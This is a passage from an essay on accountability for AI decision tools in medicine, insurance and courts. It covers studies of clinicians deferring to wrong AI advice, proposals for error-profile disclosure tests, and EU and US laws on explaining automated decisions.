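Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some basis for blaming her, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a job people are bad at, watching a car that mostly drove itself.

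Nurses who used Epic's first sepsis model were in a similar position. Only about one alert in eight was correct. If a nurse skips a correct alert, the record shows that the software warned her, and her managers may never discuss why they gave her about seven false alarms for each correct one. She can therefore get too much of the blame. When the software sends no alert, as with the patient at 52, there is no record against anyone, so it can happen that nobody is blamed.

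Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, want developers, hospitals and clinicians to be jointly accountable for decisions made with AI, partly to prevent this kind of scapegoating. Nissenbaum's problem of too many contributors still applies, since each can leave the work to the others. Joint accountability is more likely to work if each party has a definite task. For example, the developer could report error rates for patients on common drugs, and the hospital could review every patient who deteriorated without an alert.

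### What human reviewers catch

The usual remedy is to have a person check the model's output. Matthias dismissed this in a footnote, arguing that a hospital with enough experts to check every diagnosis wouldn't need the machine. He overstated the point, since AI saved work in the Swedish breast screening trial even though a radiologist still read every mammogram. But most of the savings from delegation do come from people reviewing less.

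Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some insist that staff be free to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having an employee approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. The second kind does little good if staff override the software badly, and Green cites evidence that they usually do. American judges, for example, have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. The third kind depends on reviewers understanding the model and not relying on it too much, and Green found little evidence that explanations or training achieve either.

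Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes weak software easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. If judges can't tell when COMPAS is wrong, their discretion does little to address the court's worries about the software's errors. The agency using the software can also blame the judge when something goes wrong.

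More recent experiments mostly support Green's view of reviewers' ability to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of cases, so these figures don't apply to ordinary practice, but the study shows that expertise gives only partial protection.

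Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than the rest.

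#### Two ways to count the same mistakes

The danger looks small in other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in only 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists became less accurate by adopting the model's mistakes in 12 observations, or 0.2%.

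These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations. They switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But the physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48 decisions. Those were the only decisions in which a reviewer could have protected a patient by keeping the original answer, and the physicians switched in 35% of them.

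The 7% and the 0.2% are also shares of all assessments, so they could be low because reviewers resist bad advice or because the model rarely gives bad advice.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their own correct answer over a chatbot's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong answer in its cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the widespread view that giving doctors sources to click on is the cure for a chatbot's errors.

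The same physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a tool, but it would have no good basis for telling patients that the doctors would catch the tool's mistakes.

Doctors may behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments and found no detectable difference between their notes and those of doctors who hadn't used it. This is reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a serious error, since missing an occasional one would hardly change the average note.

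### Conditions for useful review

A reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the model, and the authority to overrule it. The evidence for each is uneven.

Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is far longer than Cigna's 1.2 seconds but still too short to read a medical history. More time isn't a complete answer, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as experts without it, though the time-pressured group's estimates ended up further from the truth.

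Some of the evidence for giving reviewers independent information comes from the courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study that tried to explain why some judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from its advice. When the researchers added facts from the case files to a model of the judges' decisions, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better and the unsuccessful judges' decisions worse. The successful judges were apparently using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a file has no access to such facts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to a model as its output becomes harder to check.

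*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave way to the model in 35% of the cases that mattered. But recording the first judgment does make every change of mind visible, so a hospital could send those cases to a second doctor who hasn't seen the model's advice.

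People may have formal authority to overrule a model but be unable to use it in practice. STAT reported that managers at naviHealth held employees to nH Predict's estimates. If so, those employees weren't free to disagree with it. A milder version of the problem arises when reviewers have to write a justification for overruling the model but can agree with one click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring reasons for agreement as well, and having auditors check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

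An institution can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work. Suppose it puts 50 wrong recommendations into 1,000 files and the reviewers catch 20, or 40%. At that rate, if the model makes 500 mistakes a year, about 300 will get through. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they produce such evidence, publish it with a written justification, and wait for public approval. That would be slow, and an agency could write a persuasive justification for a bad system. But it would put the burden on the people who choose the software rather than the clerk who uses it.

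No reviewer, however good, would have helped the patient at 52, because the software never sent her case to anyone.

### Lopsided errors as grounds for disclosure

If reviewers can't be relied on to catch errors case by case, outsiders need some way to tell when an institution's errors deserve investigation. Cofone and Strandburg propose a test based on the relationship between a principal and an agent who acts for them, such as a homeowner and a builder. The agent knows more about the work and may cut corners the principal can't see. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and an institution as its agent wherever the law gives the institution duties toward the public, such as a duty not to discriminate. This applies even if the institution is a private company.

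An agent of this kind has reasons to prefer some errors over others. An insurer pays for every treatment it wrongly approves, while the patient bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal. The test therefore starts with an error profile, a count of each kind of mistake for each group of people. Cofone and Strandburg define the errors from the perspective of the person the decision is about, so a false negative is a benefit wrongly refused and a false positive is one wrongly given.

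In this invented example, an insurer's software decides 10,000 requests for treatment, and independent clinicians later judge which patients met the coverage criteria.

| | Patients under 75 | Patients 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria, approved | 5,850 | 1,360 |
| Met the criteria, refused (false negative) | 150 | 140 |
| Did not meet them, approved (false positive) | 450 | 10 |
| Did not meet them, refused | 1,550 | 490 |
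| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The insurer could truthfully report that its software is 92.5% accurate for both age groups. But among patients who met the criteria, the software refused 2.5% of the younger ones (150 of 6,000) and 9.3% of the older ones (140 of 1,500). Three-quarters of the errors in the younger group favored the patient, while 93% of the errors in the older group favored the insurer.

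Under the test, this pattern creates a presumption that the insurer has put its own interests first, which the insurer must rebut. It might show that the treatment is dangerous for older people, so that wrongly approving it harms them more than wrongly refusing it. If it has no such reason, it must disclose more, perhaps starting with the outcome its model predicts and the sources of its training data.

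The insurer might object that patients would use this information to cheat. Cheating turns a correct refusal into a false positive, while correcting a mistake turns a false negative into a correct approval. The table shows 140 false negatives among older patients. Among younger patients, the insurer already tolerates 450 wrongful approvals, so it can't easily claim that undeserved approvals are its main worry. The table also doesn't reveal a trade secret. If the next stage would reveal something valuable, Cofone and Strandburg would limit who sees it, for example to a regulator, an independent auditor or a court.

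They argue that a model's secrecy deserves the most protection when the model makes few errors of either kind, because someone probably invested a lot in it. Secrecy deserves the least protection when the model makes many errors, because there is little worth copying.

#### Where the test can fail

The test depends on who decides which patients met the criteria. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximations, such as an intensive review of a sample or the developer's own test data, but relying on the developer's data is risky. The manufacturer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have concealed the harm by counting errors in predicted cost, which would have produced a balanced profile for Black and White patients. An insurer that counts a refusal as correct unless someone appeals would also pass the test.

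Groups can also have different error rates for innocent reasons. When the share of patients who meet the criteria differs between groups, even a well-calibrated model will usually have different error rates for each. This is a good reason to treat uneven error rates as grounds for a presumption instead of proof. In the table, though, 75% of patients in both groups met the criteria, so a difference in need can't explain the gap.

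The test works better for hospitals and insurers than for search engines and news feeds. A clinician can judge whether a patient met written criteria, but there are no such criteria for whether the sewing-machine site deserved fourth place. As a rough equivalent, Google could compare its raters' preferences for small and large sites.

If an institution says it does not know its system's error rates, Cofone and Strandburg would count that against it, and they suggest that policymakers might ban the system until the institution knows them.

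### What the law reveals, and to whom

No law in the table below requires an institution to publish error rates for each group of people it affects, though the laws do grant narrower kinds of access.

| Law | What it can reveal | Who gets to see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | How an automated decision used someone's personal data | That person, on request | In force since 2018 |
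| AI Act's right to explanation, EU | The AI's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | People affected by certain high-risk systems | Depends on rules that the EU has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Main ranking criteria; internal data on risks to society | Users see the criteria; approved researchers can request the data | In force; requests for internal data possible since October 2025 |
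| New Product Liability Directive, EU | Evidence about an allegedly defective product, now including software | An injured person, through a court | Covers products sold from December 9, 2026 |
| Health records certification rule, US | A predictive tool's purpose, training data and test results | Hospitals and clinicians | Took effect in January 2025; the government proposed dropping it that December |
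| Senate Bill 1120, California | An insurer's AI tools and its policies for using them | State regulators | In force since January 2025 |

The strongest individual right comes from the GDPR, as the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This resembles the limited disclosure Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

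The right is clearest for decisions made solely by automated means, so an institution may be able to avoid it by adding the kind of human rubber stamp Green describes. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A hospital could still argue that its alerts are only advice to a nurse.

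The AI Act won't fill this gap for most patients. Its right to an explanation covers emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, among other uses, but not ordinary search engines, news feeds or most software that counts as a medical device. The act will also require measures that help the people overseeing high-risk systems stay aware of automation bias, but the trial with physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness isn't much protection.

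The US rule on certified health records software was designed to help the people who choose and use a model, not the patients it scores. It required developers to show clinicians 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including how they had tested its validity and fairness. With that information, the hospital might have asked about patients on heart drugs. A separate federal law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so in principle opaque software gets more scrutiny.

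In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), Lee Rodriguez argues that American informed consent law still assumes a human mind made the diagnosis, and that doctors generally don't have to tell patients when AI shaped it. (Texas is an exception, with a 2025 law that requires doctors to disclose AI they use for diagnosis.) Rodriguez would require disclosure once AI becomes a meaningful participant in a diagnosis, without requiring anyone to explain how it works. Patients would then at least know there is something to ask about, but they would soon stop reading the disclosure if every letter from the hospital carried the same sentence about AI.

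California's law goes beyond disclosure by barring insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional has to make that decision, taking account of the patient's own medical history. This is close to the rule for WISeR's vendors, and its effect also depends on how much time and freedom the professional gets. The law doesn't entitle patients to see what the software recommended, and it doesn't cover Medicare.

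For news feeds, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a reader like the retired teacher a description of their main ranking criteria, and requires the largest platforms to offer a version of the feed that doesn't use a profile of her. She couldn't learn from either that the newspaper's posts had gone. Researchers could find that out from the platform's records, which the act lets them apply for through a national regulator when they are studying risks to society. Platforms don't always cooperate, though. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

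The product liability rules may matter most to someone who has already been injured. A court can order a software company to hand over evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove. The patient at 52 would no longer need to work out how the model reached her score, but she would still have to discover that a model had scored her.

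### Whether institutions can be repaired

All of these tools work only if hospitals, regulators and courts remain capable of using them. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that they will not, and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as medicine, law or journalism, which organizations like hospitals put into practice. They argue that AI systems, because of how they are built, erode what institutions need to survive. When people hand their thinking to a machine, expertise no longer passes from one generation to the next. Automated decisions skip the points at which somebody might have stopped, objected or changed course. And people who deal mainly with personalized software get less practice at dealing with one another.

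Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they compare AI with an ideal of how institutions work. Many people can't afford a lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect legal help from AI is no help at all. Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He noted that Perlman's school has embraced AI and that Perlman used Claude to draft much of the reply, but he took the question seriously. Horwitz doubts that AI started the decline of institutions, because trust in them and people's commitment to their rules were falling well before language models appeared, though he allows that AI may be speeding it up.

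On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed another difficulty, that the paper makes a sweeping diagnosis but proposes modest remedies. They also considered the case for AI tools built for a particular institution instead of general-purpose ones.

Healthcare's experience counts against the claim that the design of AI itself causes the damage. A simple list of diagnoses let Cigna's doctors stop exercising judgment, while radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers using a neural network. Incentives and working arrangements seem to explain more of the difference than the technology does. Hartzog and Silbey's claim about expertise is better supported, since doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centers may have lost skill after AI arrived, but a loss of skill is far less than the death of an institution.

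Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for a different response in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI is transformative and improving fast, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations adapt than on what the models can do. They conclude that institutions need reform, and they consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected protection against AI's risks. On this view, Hartzog and Silbey have identified weaknesses to repair, and it would be a mistake to defend institutions as they are.

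The two positions disagree most about whether institutions will keep the ability to reform themselves as they delegate more of their work. A large health system with its own statisticians can test a model without using its output in care, compare its errors across groups and refuse to buy it. A small clinic that gets its records software, models and accuracy figures from one company already has little of that ability, and internal reform will not give it access to other hospitals' data.
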